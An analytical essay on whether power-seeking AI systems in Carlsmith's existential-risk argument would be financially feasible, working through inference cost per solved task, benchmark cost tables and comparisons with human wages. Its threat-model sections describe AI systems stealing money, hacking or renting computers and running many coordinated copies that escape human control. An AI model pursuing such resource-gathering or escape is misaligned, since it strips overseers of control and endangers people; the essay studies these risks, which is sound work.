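# Inference cost per task as evidence that advanced AI systems are financially feasible

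## What the feasibility clause says and what it could require

Inference cost is the cost of running a trained AI model. Developers and independent testers now often publish it alongside a model's test scores, so readers can see how many tasks the model solved and how much each one cost. Companies can use these figures when deciding whether to use a model. The figures also bear on a question in the theory of AI risk, which is whether AI systems able to take power from humans would be affordable enough for anyone to build.

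### Carlsmith's argument and its first premise

The words "financially feasible" come from an argument that Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out while working at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each one assumes that the earlier ones are true, and Carlsmith attached a subjective probability to each:

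1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Building them so that they do not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
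4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and with great effect, for instance by collectively causing more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

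The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and had warned from the start that the numbers were unstable. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. The total changes in proportion to premise 1, so raising that premise from 65% to 80% and keeping the others fixed would raise the original total from 5.1% to 6.3%.

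Philosophers still dispute the argument, mostly on points other than feasibility. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, treats it as a leading formulation of the worry and attacks the idea behind premises 3 and 4, that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that none of the leading defences of that idea is strong enough to support the argument. Neither criticism depends on what the systems would cost.

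Carlsmith calls the systems in premise 1 APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system must have all three properties to count.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system may consist of many smaller systems working together, but it has to automate the tasks more or less fully. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low, and some systems that meet it would pose little threat on their own.

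Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to reach objectives, using a model of how the world works. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo qualify. Thermostats do not, and neither does a program that only writes a business plan because a user asked for one, unless it writes the plan to advance an objective of its own.

A system has strategic awareness if it plans with a model of the world that is broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only a Go board.

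The definition doesn't mention money, which comes up only in the words "and financially feasible" (the feasibility clause). Carlsmith says very little about this clause and names no price or buyer. In the premise and the short section defending it, he uses the verbs "build", "develop" and "create", and doesn't discuss the cost of running a finished system. In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, he summarised the first stage of the argument as a claim about when it will become possible to build dangerous systems, and left out financial feasibility.

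The probability has the same gap. Carlsmith gives a single figure of 65% for "possible/financially feasible" and says that it comes mainly from his own forecast of AI progress. Readers can't work out from this how likely he thought the systems were to be affordable if the capability arrives. They can infer only that the capability and affordability must each be at least 65% likely, and that affordability must also be at least 65% likely given the capability. A reader can therefore accept the 65% while thinking that affordability is nearly certain once the capability exists, or that it is 80% likely at that point and the capability itself is a little over 80% likely.

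Later forecasts kept the capability and cost conditions together. The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, about Carlsmith's premises. As Carlsmith reported in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), their combined forecast for premise 1 was 80%, well above his own. But they gave only a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Carlsmith noted that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether that difference justifies so wide a gap. If the wording of the capability condition can change a forecast that much, the wording of the cost condition deserves care too.

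### Tokens, agents and time horizons

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Inference is running the model to process these tokens, and each one takes some computation. Training is a large expense that comes before a model's release, whereas inference costs money every time the model is used. Providers usually charge by the token. The list price is the published price per million tokens, and it is normally lower for text the model reads than for text it writes. It may be higher than the provider's own cost, to include a profit margin, or lower, to gain market share.

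For a short answer these sums are tiny. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens written. An answer of 1,000 tokens then costs one cent. Many recent models, however, write out long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer, and 50,000 tokens of reasoning would bring the same answer to about 50 cents. The bill grows again when the model works as an agent. Here a surrounding program lets the model act: the model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the result, and the model decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times over. An agent that wrote five million tokens in the course of a long job would cost $50 at this price, before counting all the text it had to read. (An agent in this everyday sense need not be an APS system. The word describes how people have set the model up, while Carlsmith's conditions concern what the system can do and how it chooses its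 actions.)

Spending more at the point of use, known as inference scaling, also improves results. This challenges the older assumption that a model's abilities depend mainly on the resources used to train it, which regulators wrote into law as thresholds on training compute. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* from the Centre for the Governance of AI gives two examples. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations in training to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26. The report suggests that the assumptions behind such thresholds may be breaking down.

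Much the same applies to Premise 1. If a model fails a task on a budget of $5 but solves it on a budget of $5,000, we can't say whether it can do the task without specifying a budget. "Possible" and "financially feasible" looked like separate conditions in 2021, but they are now harder to distinguish.

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then gives the tasks to the AI agent and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form:

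p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

This measure takes little account of cost. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that METR took the geometric mean of the successful humans' times as the length of a task. The humans could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running past eight hours. The twelve models in the study had no time limit and a generous allowance of tokens, so they could fail only by being wrong. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to nearly two hours for o3, released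 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Growth then sped up to about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's 2026 revision of the measure. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its revised set contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

So the horizon is good evidence about the first half of premise 1 but provides almost none about the second. METR's curve would look the same whether a model with a one-month horizon cost $100 or $1 million per task. Longer tasks tend to need longer and more expensive runs, but they also take more hours of paid human work, and the horizon alone does not show which cost grows faster.

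### Choosing a reading

How cost figures affect the probability of premise 1 depends on what "financially feasible" requires. Suppose an AI system can carry out a first-rate research project for $2 million in inference, and a human team would charge $500,000 for work of the same quality. If the clause requires only that someone could pay for the system, it is feasible, because a large company or a government could. If the system must compete with humans on price, it is not feasible, because almost nobody would choose it over the human team on that basis. If the clause requires that someone could buy enough of the system's work to change the balance of power in the world, the answer is uncertain. An organisation with $10 billion to spend could commission 5,000 such projects, which might or might not be enough.

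#### (a) Some actor can pay to build the system and run it at least once

This reading is the closest to what Carlsmith wrote. Calling a bridge or a particle collider financially feasible ordinarily means that someone could find the money for it, whether or not it pays for itself. The structure of the argument also supports this reading, because premise 2 already covers whether anyone would have good reason to build APS systems, and Carlsmith understands "incentives" there broadly enough to include cost comparisons. In his example, people will pay well for tables and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, so there are incentives to make flammable tables even if buyers would be just as happy with safe ones. Thorstad sorts the objections similarly in the 2024 paper, labeling premise 1 "Possibility", directing technological objections at it, and placing financial objections under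 "Incentives".

Under this reading, the evidence must show that the total cost of training a system and completing at least one substantial run falls within the budget of some company or state. A cost per task helps only as an absolute amount, so comparing it with human pay is irrelevant. Existing systems pass this test trivially, since any published evaluation shows that somebody paid to run the model. The test is informative only for future systems whose total cost is not yet known.

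It fits a threat that starts with one very capable system, inside a laboratory or a government programme, that gathers further resources for itself. The means Carlsmith lists include stealing money, investing it, selling services, and hacking into, buying or renting computers. If a system could do these things well, its operators would need to pay only the initial costs. Carlsmith adds that how much it could gain depends on where it starts and on the opposition it meets, and he does not think the danger requires a single system that comes to dominate the world.

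Reading (a) is too permissive. A system that cost $1 billion a week to run would satisfy it if one government ran the system for a week. It is hard to see how such a system would reach the widespread deployment that premises 4 and 5 seem to concern. Someone who adopts this reading can be confident that the clause is true, but will probably face some of the same doubt about cost later in the argument.

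#### (b) The system does the work more cheaply than people do

Carlsmith has some sympathy for this standard but does not adopt it. In a footnote to his definition of advanced capability, he says that the sharper threshold he would prefer is machines able to do "roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers". The phrase comes from a survey of AI researchers, which he also cites among the data points around his 65% estimate for premise 1. Depending on the question's wording, the experts' median probability that machines would reach that level by 2066 was above 30% or above 50%. The same experts gave only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by that year, and this inconsistency led Carlsmith to put little weight on the exact figures. Still, part of the background to his estimate comes from answers to a question about relative cost.

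The cost ratio is what the AI costs for a task divided by what a human would cost for the same task. If it is below 1, the AI is cheaper. An APS system excels at work that confers power, so the ratio has to be below 1 for that kind of work. A low ratio for finding security flaws or running experiments therefore matters much more than a low ratio for answering customers' emails. The AI's work also has to be as good as the human's.

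This reading fits a threat that spreads through the economy. Firms adopt AI systems because they save money, competitors follow, and in time systems with flawed objectives do most of the research and run most of the businesses. Carlsmith describes the human position as tenuous once the most capable systems seek power in unintended ways and drive most scientific, technological and economic growth. Low cost is the most natural explanation of how that would happen.

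A ratio below 1 is enough to make running the system feasible, because whoever now pays people to do the work can pay to run the system instead and keep the difference. It doesn't show that enough customers will switch to repay the cost of training. But a ratio below 1 isn't necessary, and Carlsmith adds, in the same footnote where he states the sharper threshold, that the threats he has in mind could arise even if that threshold isn't met.

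The reason is that buyers care about what they get as well as what they pay. Write W for the cost of the human work and C for the cost of the AI, and let V_h and V_a be what the buyer gains from each. The buyer does better with the AI when V_a − C is greater than V_h − W, which rearranges to

C/W < 1 + (V_a − V_h)/W

If the two results are worth the same, the right-hand side is 1 and the buyer should choose whichever is cheaper. If the AI's result is worth more, because it is better or arrives sooner, the buyer can rationally accept a ratio above 1. In the invented research project, W was $500,000 and C was $2 million, a ratio of 4. A buyer would still choose the AI if its work were worth over $1.5 million more than the human team's. That threshold is low for a drug company in a patent race or a health ministry in a pandemic.

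States and secret projects are the clearest cases of actors that would pay more for AI than for human labour. Carlsmith's list of what might draw decision-makers to deploy a risky system includes profit, but also power for a company, a country or its allies, prestige, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping someone else from getting there first. He adds that in a military conflict some actors may knowingly accept a real risk of their own destruction. Such actors will not be put off by paying several times the going wage. A covert programme may also find it hard to recruit a thousand specialists unnoticed, and would pay a premium for work that needs no recruits.

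A comparison with wages is also not always possible. By definition, an APS system outperforms the best humans at certain tasks. If no human could produce the result at all, there is no W to divide by, and the cost ratio is undefined. These may be the cases that matter most for the argument.

The willingness to overpay has limits. A ministry that pays twenty times the human rate gets a twentieth as much labour for its money. That could make sense for a few decisive tasks, such as breaking into a rival's networks, but it wouldn't for replacing the civil service. A high cost ratio therefore makes dangers that depend on widespread use of AI less plausible, but it doesn't rule out those that depend on only a few tasks.

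#### (c) The system can run in enough copies to matter

Carlsmith never states this condition in premise 1, but the later premises depend on something like it. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is a collective total, and the disempowerment in premise 5 happens "in aggregate". He also points out that even a system far better than the best individual workers may be no match for the best human organisations equipped with the best technology. One way to close that gap is for the system to use extra computing power to run many copies of itself, which might share information and coordinate much more effectively than groups of people can.

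To apply this reading one needs the cost of keeping a copy at work and the size of somebody's budget. If a copy costs c dollars an hour and runs for H hours a year, a yearly budget B pays for

N = B / (c × H)

copies. There are 8,760 hours in a year. At $50 an hour, $1 billion keeps about 2,280 copies running day and night. At $5 an hour it keeps about 22,800, and at $5,000 an hour only 23. What counts as enough depends on the human organisation that the copies would have to rival. Twenty-three tireless experts make a good research group. Twenty thousand, if they really are better than the best humans, might outmatch any national laboratory.

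An estimate on this reading has to consider the supply of hardware as well as prices. List prices apply to small purchases, and someone who wanted to run a million copies of a system at once could face a shortage of chips long before running out of money. Carlsmith expects that in an economy driven by AI, computing power may be plentiful but also in heavy demand, and he notes that factories for advanced chips cost billions of dollars.

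Reading (c) fits the threat of a large, coordinated workforce of AI systems, whether they obey a government, serve a company or have escaped human control. That workforce need not be cheaper than people. A state could run ten thousand copies at three times the cost of human workers, in which case the clause would hold on reading (c) but fail on reading (b). The opposite could happen if chips were scarce, because a few users might get work done at half the human cost while no one could run thousands of copies.

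#### Keeping the rest of the argument consistent

Reading (a) seems to fit Carlsmith's words best, and (c) seems to fit best with what premises 4 and 5 need. Reading (b) is useful in practice because evaluation reports provide the most direct evidence about it, and if it holds for the relevant tasks, then (a) follows for running the system. The choice of reading depends heavily on which danger the estimate is about. A cost ratio of 10 should not reassure an analyst worried about a secret military programme. If the worry is gradual displacement across the economy, an analyst would learn little from knowing that a single government could afford a single run.

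The later premises have to match the chosen reading of the feasibility clause. Someone who requires AI to be cheaper than people in premise 1 has already assumed much of the incentive that premise 2 covers. They should raise the 80% accordingly, or they will count the same doubt about cost twice. The doubt could also be left out altogether. Carlsmith's 65% rests mainly on the expected course of AI progress, and the 20% he leaves for premise 2 being false comes mainly from the possibility that useful AI will not need planning and strategic awareness. Neither figure clearly accounts for the possibility that APS systems can exist but are too expensive to use. Some forecasters avoid the problem by including a price in the premise itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), for example, specifies an hourly running cost.

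| Reading | The clause holds when | Number needed | Threat it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Affordable once | Some actor can pay to build the system and run it at least once | Total bill in dollars, set against the largest budget any actor would commit | One system in a laboratory or state project that gains further resources for itself |
| (b) Cheaper than people | The system does power-conferring work for less than humans of equal quality charge | Cost ratio on those tasks, which must be below 1 | Flawed systems that spread through the economy because they save money |
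| (c) Affordable in bulk | Some actor can keep enough copies running to rival a large human organisation | Yearly cost per copy, set against a budget and the supply of chips | A large, coordinated workforce of AI systems |

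## Working out the cost per solved task from an evaluation report

To compare an AI system with people on price, an analyst needs the system's cost per solved task. Evaluation reports rarely state this figure, but they usually give a success rate and either the total cost or the token counts needed to calculate it. The arithmetic is simple, but it is harder to establish what the total cost covers, what counted as a success and what spending limit the evaluator set for the model.

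### From tokens to the cost of an attempt

An attempt is one try at a task, successful or not. Its cost is

C = (p_in × n_in) + (p_cache × n_cache) + (p_out × n_out) + X

Here n_in is the number of tokens the model reads for the first time, n_cache the number it reads again from a stored copy, and n_out the number it writes, including its reasoning. Each p is the matching price. X is the cost of everything else: rented computers, paid searches, experiments, and checking the result.

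In long agent runs, cached tokens often make up most of the total. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the surrounding program sends it the whole history again at every step. If each step adds k tokens, the model reads about k × n(n + 1)/2 tokens over n steps, which grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers therefore store the processed history in a cache and charge much less for reading it again. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model, lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads.

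Take an invented run of 200 steps at these prices, in which each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model writes half of them. The model reads 20.1 million tokens, but only 200,000 of them are new. The new ones cost $1.60, the 19.9 million cached ones $3.98 and the 100,000 written ones $4.00, for a total of $9.58. Someone who applied the ordinary input price to everything the model read would arrive at about $165. (Some providers also charge a premium for writing to the cache, which this example leaves out.)

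X is often small for office work and programming, but it could easily exceed the cost of tokens in research, where one attempt may include training another model or running a physical experiment.

### From attempts to successes

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of one correct solution. For a model m and a problem p,

v(m, p) = C_m(p) / R_m(p)

where C is the expected cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. The formula comes from imagining a buyer who keeps trying until something works. If attempts are independent, the first success comes on attempt k with probability (1 − R)^(k−1) × R, and the average of k is 1/R. A model that costs $4 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts on average, so a success costs $16. If R is zero, the cost is infinite, which is the right answer for a task the model can't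 do at any price.

Independence is a strong assumption. A model that scores 25% on a test might solve every task one time in four, or it might solve a quarter of the tasks every time and the rest never. In the first case, ten attempts at each task would solve about 94% of them. In the second, the extra attempts would gain nothing. A report based on one attempt per task can't distinguish the two cases, so Erol and colleagues prescribe several independent attempts at each problem. (They also use the measure to track how costs fall over time.)

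The buyer must also be able to recognise a success, or they won't know when to stop. Software tests and machine-checked proofs do this cheaply. If a person has to review each attempt at a cost of k, the cost per solved task becomes (C + k)/R. A $50 review would raise the cost in the example from $16 to $216, most of it for review. OpenAI's GDPval study of professional tasks includes human review in its cost comparisons for this reason.

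Cheap but unreliable checks create a different problem. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and also a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that each accepted error later costs the buyer L. The true cost of a correct answer is then

C/R + L × f × (1 − R)/R

If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers (f = 20%), the buyer accepts 40% of attempts and seems to pay only $10 for each success, but three in eight of the accepted answers are wrong. If each error does $1,000 of damage, the cost per correct answer is $616. Having the model answer several times and taking the most common answer avoids the need for a checker, but Erol and colleagues found that both this technique and asking the model to refine its own answer rarely improved results enough to justify the extra spending.

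### A worked example: Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, with more than 250 industry experts. The experts supplied projects that had taken them days or weeks, such as turning a company's annual filing into structured financial data or reproducing an animation in 3D software. The agent works on a rented virtual machine for up to five hours. A program then scores the output, except in about 7% of the workflows, where a language model does, and the agent must earn full credit to pass.

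The published results cover 152 public tasks and include each system's total cost of model use. Dividing that total by 152 gives the cost per attempt, and dividing the cost per attempt by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task.

| System | Pass rate | Total model cost | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 22.0% | $2,402 | $15.80 | $72 |
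| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 24.0% | $570 | $3.75 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | 20.7% | $180 | $1.18 | $5.70 |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 20.4% | $87 | $0.57 | $2.80 |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenClaw | 5.9% | $29 | $0.19 | $3.20 |

These figures are slightly uncertain because the benchmark's three difficulty tiers have 160 places in total, and some tasks fill two of them. If the totals count those tasks twice, every cost is about 5% too high, and the corrected figures for the first two systems are about $68 and $15 per solved task. The totals also exclude the cost of renting machines.

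The first two rows show why a score alone is weak evidence of feasibility. Fable 5 solved slightly fewer tasks than GPT-5.5 and cost more than four times as much per success. The program around the model also affects the cost. GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much per success in Cursor as in Codex, though it also solved fewer tasks in Cursor. A model with a low cost per success may still solve only a narrow range of tasks. MiniMax M2.7 cost about the same per success as Composer 2.5 but solved fewer than a third as many tasks, and the ones it solved are probably among the easiest.

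The average also mixes tasks of very different difficulty. On the easiest tier, running Fable 5 cost $953 and it passed about 23 of 67 tasks, or $41 per success. On the hardest tier, running it on 38 tasks cost $840 and it passed none. The $72 average includes that $840, so it is too high for the easy tasks. It also doesn't apply to the hard tasks, where the measured cost per success is infinite. Work that confers power is more likely to resemble the hard tasks.

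A cost per solved task calculated from overall results is the average cost per attempt divided by the average success rate. With cost c_i and success rate r_i on task i, it equals Σc_i / Σr_i. Erol and colleagues instead compute c_i / r_i for each problem and average the results. Suppose a test has two tasks that each cost $4 per attempt, and the model solves one 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The first method gives $4/0.5, or $8. The second gives $4.44 and $40 for the two tasks, which average $22.22. If the model never solves the harder task, the first method's result rises only to $8.89, while the second's becomes infinite.

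Both numbers are correct, but they apply to different buyers. The ratio of averages gives the spending per success for someone who tries every task once and keeps whatever works. Someone who needs every task done needs the average over tasks. This includes anyone carrying out a plan that depends on all its steps, so the ratio of averages will often be too optimistic for APS systems.

The benchmark table also gives running times, which help estimate how many copies an actor could afford to run. Fable 5 ran for a total of 213 hours at about $11 per hour, and GPT-5.5 in Codex ran for 390 hours at about $1.50 per hour.

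### Why the price per token misleads

Models differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same job, so list prices alone are a poor way to compare their costs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) compares two models that had the same list price in September 2026, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Both also scored 53 on the Intelligence Index, which combines the results of tests that Artificial Analysis runs itself. But Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, largely because Astra generated 27,000 tokens per task and Fable 5.1 generated 78,000.

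A model with more expensive tokens can also cost only a little more to use. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra's cost per task was only about 60% higher on the Intelligence Index. On a separate index of programming tasks, it was about 15% higher because Astra used a third as many tokens.

Price cuts can mislead in the same way. When Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, it cut the price of cache reads by 75% and left the other prices unchanged. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the cost per task still rose by 20%, from $3.14 to $3.76, because the new model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. Without the price cut, the cost per task would have been about $5.16.

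By November the differences were larger. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Sol, priced at $2 and $10, matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. Based on token prices alone, the figure would have been 20%.

These figures are costs per attempt, and no single success rate can convert them into costs per solved task, because the index combines pass rates with other kinds of score, including ratings from head-to-head comparisons. The figures also depend on the tasks in the index, which change. Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on September 1 and $7.63 on September 9, while its score fell from 66 to 53, which suggests that the tasks became harder, not that the model changed. A later page, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists $10.85 at the same token prices, so the near-tripling across the three figures does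 not reflect a rise in the model's price.

### How the evaluator's budget changes both numbers

Evaluators decide how long a model may work, partly through an effort setting on the model itself, and that decision affects both the success rate and the cost. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.1 at five effort levels. The highest level scored 66 and the lowest scored 58, but the highest used eleven times as many output tokens. The second-highest level scored 65 at $2.72 per task, so the highest level cost $1.04 more per task for one additional point.

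The most systematic evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each run had a limit of between 5 million and 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. When the history grew too long, the model replaced earlier parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the evaluators told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other they only acknowledged receiving it. Every model made five attempts at each task in each condition. The study also drew on two earlier sets of hacking tests, which used an overlapping group of models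 and token limits of 50 million and 100 million.

The gains from a larger budget varied widely. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation added here. It assumes that tokens cost an average of $1 per million and that every run used the entire extra allowance.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in success rate (points) | Most that each extra success could cost |
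|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | $42 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | $77 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | $210 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | $5,200 |

HealthBench, a medical test with graded scores, gained only 0.3 points when the budget rose from 16,000 tokens to 10 million. These figures are averages across models whose results differed widely, and the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro was so small that it may be zero. Real prices would also differ, because runs that are mostly reasoning have a larger share of expensive output tokens. Even so, the values in the last column vary more than a hundredfold, entirely because different kinds of work respond differently to extra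 tokens.

All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the first hacking set, which has 71 short challenges. Three of five were still improving at 100 million on the other, a simulated attack with 32 milestones. Hacking can confer power, so a tight token cap would understate ability in an area that matters for premise 1. This understatement also seems to grow over time, since newer models usually made better use of large budgets. They solved harder tasks and were more consistent, but their token use per success fell less regularly.

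The effect on cost can be written down exactly. Let S(t) be the share of runs that have succeeded by the time they have used t tokens. If each run stops when it succeeds or when it reaches a cap B, the average number of tokens used is the integral of 1 − S(t) from 0 to B, and

cost per solved task = price per token × ∫₀ᴮ (1 − S(t)) dt / S(B)

Suppose that S, the share of tasks solved, rises steadily to 60% at 2 million tokens and then stays flat, and that a million tokens cost $1. With a cap of 2 million tokens, the average run uses 1.4 million and each success costs $2.33. With a cap of 20 million, the model solves the same tasks, but the failing runs continue to the higher cap and each success costs $14.33. If the runs have no way to detect success, so that successful runs also continue to the cap, each success costs $33. With a cap of 500,000 tokens, the reported success rate is 15%, although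 the model can reach 60%, and each success costs $3.08.

A high cost per solved task may mean only that the evaluator let failing runs continue long after extra spending had stopped raising the score. Evaluators have good reason to do this, because they have to go past the limit of a model's ability to find it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots scores on a set of interactive puzzles against cost per task, notes that gains typically level off as models spend longer thinking. The useful number for the feasibility clause is the cost at which the score stops rising, and readers can find it only if the report gives the score at several levels of spending.

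The comparison also depends on whether the model receives feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers doubled the success rate when the evaluators told the model whether it was right, and raised it by about 40% when they did not. Even the 40% figure is generous, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most of the benchmarks. A buyer with no reliable way to check answers should expect rates closer to those lower ones.

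### What a report must disclose

Kapoor, Stroebl, Siegel and colleagues argued early on, in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), that evaluations of agents should report and control for cost. Practice has since improved, though unevenly. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of AI agents for computer security, caps the dollar cost of each run and reports success at every level of spending up to the cap, so readers can calculate the cost per solved question directly. To estimate cost in general use, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the providers' own token counts with regular measurements of how often each model's input comes from the cache, because the cache rate during a single test may be unusual.

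Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, an archived leaderboard for the benchmark's first version, lists an estimated cost for each system. GPT-6 Astra passed 34.2% of the tasks for $1,100, or roughly $22 per success, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol passed 32.2% for $318, or roughly $7 per success. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the current leaderboard, gives running times and output tokens but no longer gives costs. Output tokens are a poor substitute because they leave out the cost of the tokens a system reads. On the first version, Astra wrote 6.3 million tokens, which comes to $315 at its launch price, less than a third of its total cost. The rest was the cost of reading 581 million tokens.

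For a reader to calculate a cost per solved task and know what it means, a report has to disclose:

1. The exact model, its effort setting and the program that ran it, along with any other model that handled part of the work.
2. The tokens used per attempt, with separate counts for new input, cache reads, cache writes and output.
3. The prices applied and their date, and whether they are list prices or estimates. ARC Prize, for example, later revised its estimate of what OpenAI's o3 had cost on the ARC-AGI puzzles.
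4. Costs other than tokens, including machines, paid tools, experiments and human review.
5. The number of attempts at each task, and the cost and result for each task separately, so that readers can see which tasks the model never solved.
6. The limit on tokens, money, steps or time, and the share of runs that reached it.
7. The success rate at several levels of spending below the limit.
8. Whether the model learned during the run if its answers were right, and which of its answers counted.
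9. How the evaluators judged success, and how often their method accepts wrong answers.
10. The version of the benchmark and the list of tasks.

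## Comparing the cost with what a human would charge

The cost ratio compares the AI's cost, calculated from token counts and prices, with the human cost, which is the hours a person needs multiplied by an hourly rate. Researchers have made quite different choices about both the hours and the rate.

### Setting the human price

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of professional tasks, used the median wage in each occupation, which works out at about $54 an hour, the lowest wage among the studies in this section. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) priced AI researchers' time at $119 an hour. METR (2026) used $150, which matches a junior AI researcher's salary of $300,000 a year. If an AI system costs $100 to do work that takes a person an hour, its cost ratio is 1.9 at the lowest of these wages and 0.67 at the highest.

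The cost of an AI system should be compared with the wage of the people who would otherwise do the work. For the puzzles in the ARC-AGI test, which ordinary people can solve, the human price is only about $5 a task. An APS system has to outperform the best humans at work that confers power, so the people it would replace are expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the median wage probably understates what their experts would charge, since those experts had 14 years of experience on average. Wages also leave out what an employer pays for benefits, equipment and management.

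Estimating the human hours raises similar problems. People fail too, and a buyer who has to hire three experts to get one good result pays for all three. Many experts now work with AI, so a baseline of unaided people may overstate the cost of hiring an expert. Somebody usually has to check the result, whether a person or an AI produced it. If an evaluator includes review and rework in the AI's cost but assumes that the human's first version is always acceptable, the ratio of AI cost to human cost will be too high.

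### Why one ratio is not enough

Many tasks have no single finish line. An engineer can make a program 1% faster or 10% faster, and the larger gain costs more. A cost ratio for such a task therefore has to refer to a fixed score. If x_A(s) is what the AI must spend to reach score s, and x_H(s) is what a human must spend, then

cost ratio at score s = x_A(s) / x_H(s)

In a note on measures of agent capability, METR defines "human-relative cost" as the inverse of the cost ratio, x_H(s) / x_A(s), so a human-relative cost of 5 is a cost ratio of 0.2.

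The ratio can change a great deal with the score. Suppose people improve a program by one point for every $1,000 of their time, and an agent improves it by 0.1 × √x points after spending x dollars.

| Improvement | Agent's cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | $100 | $1,000 | 0.1 |
| 5 points | $2,500 | $5,000 | 0.5 |
| 10 points | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| 20 points | $40,000 | $20,000 | 2 |

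The agent would seem ten times cheaper than people if a report gave only the first row, and twice as expensive if it gave only the last. METR thinks this pattern describes current agents well, as they beat humans at low budgets and fall behind at high ones.

A buyer who ran the agent ten times at $100 each would not gain ten points for $1,000. According to METR, an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, and one run finds most of them, leaving few for a second run.

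The expenditure horizon summarises the whole pair of curves in one number. It is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as a human who has the same money. With s_A(x) and s_H(x) for the scores that each reaches after spending x,

expenditure horizon = sup { x ≥ 0 : s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x) }

where "sup" means the upper limit of the set. In the example it is $10,000. An agent that never makes any progress has a horizon of zero. If the agent matches or beats humans at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value, but the cost ratio at a fixed score still works. METR also warns that the horizon is unstable when the two curves have similar slopes, because a small error in either one then moves the crossing point a long way.

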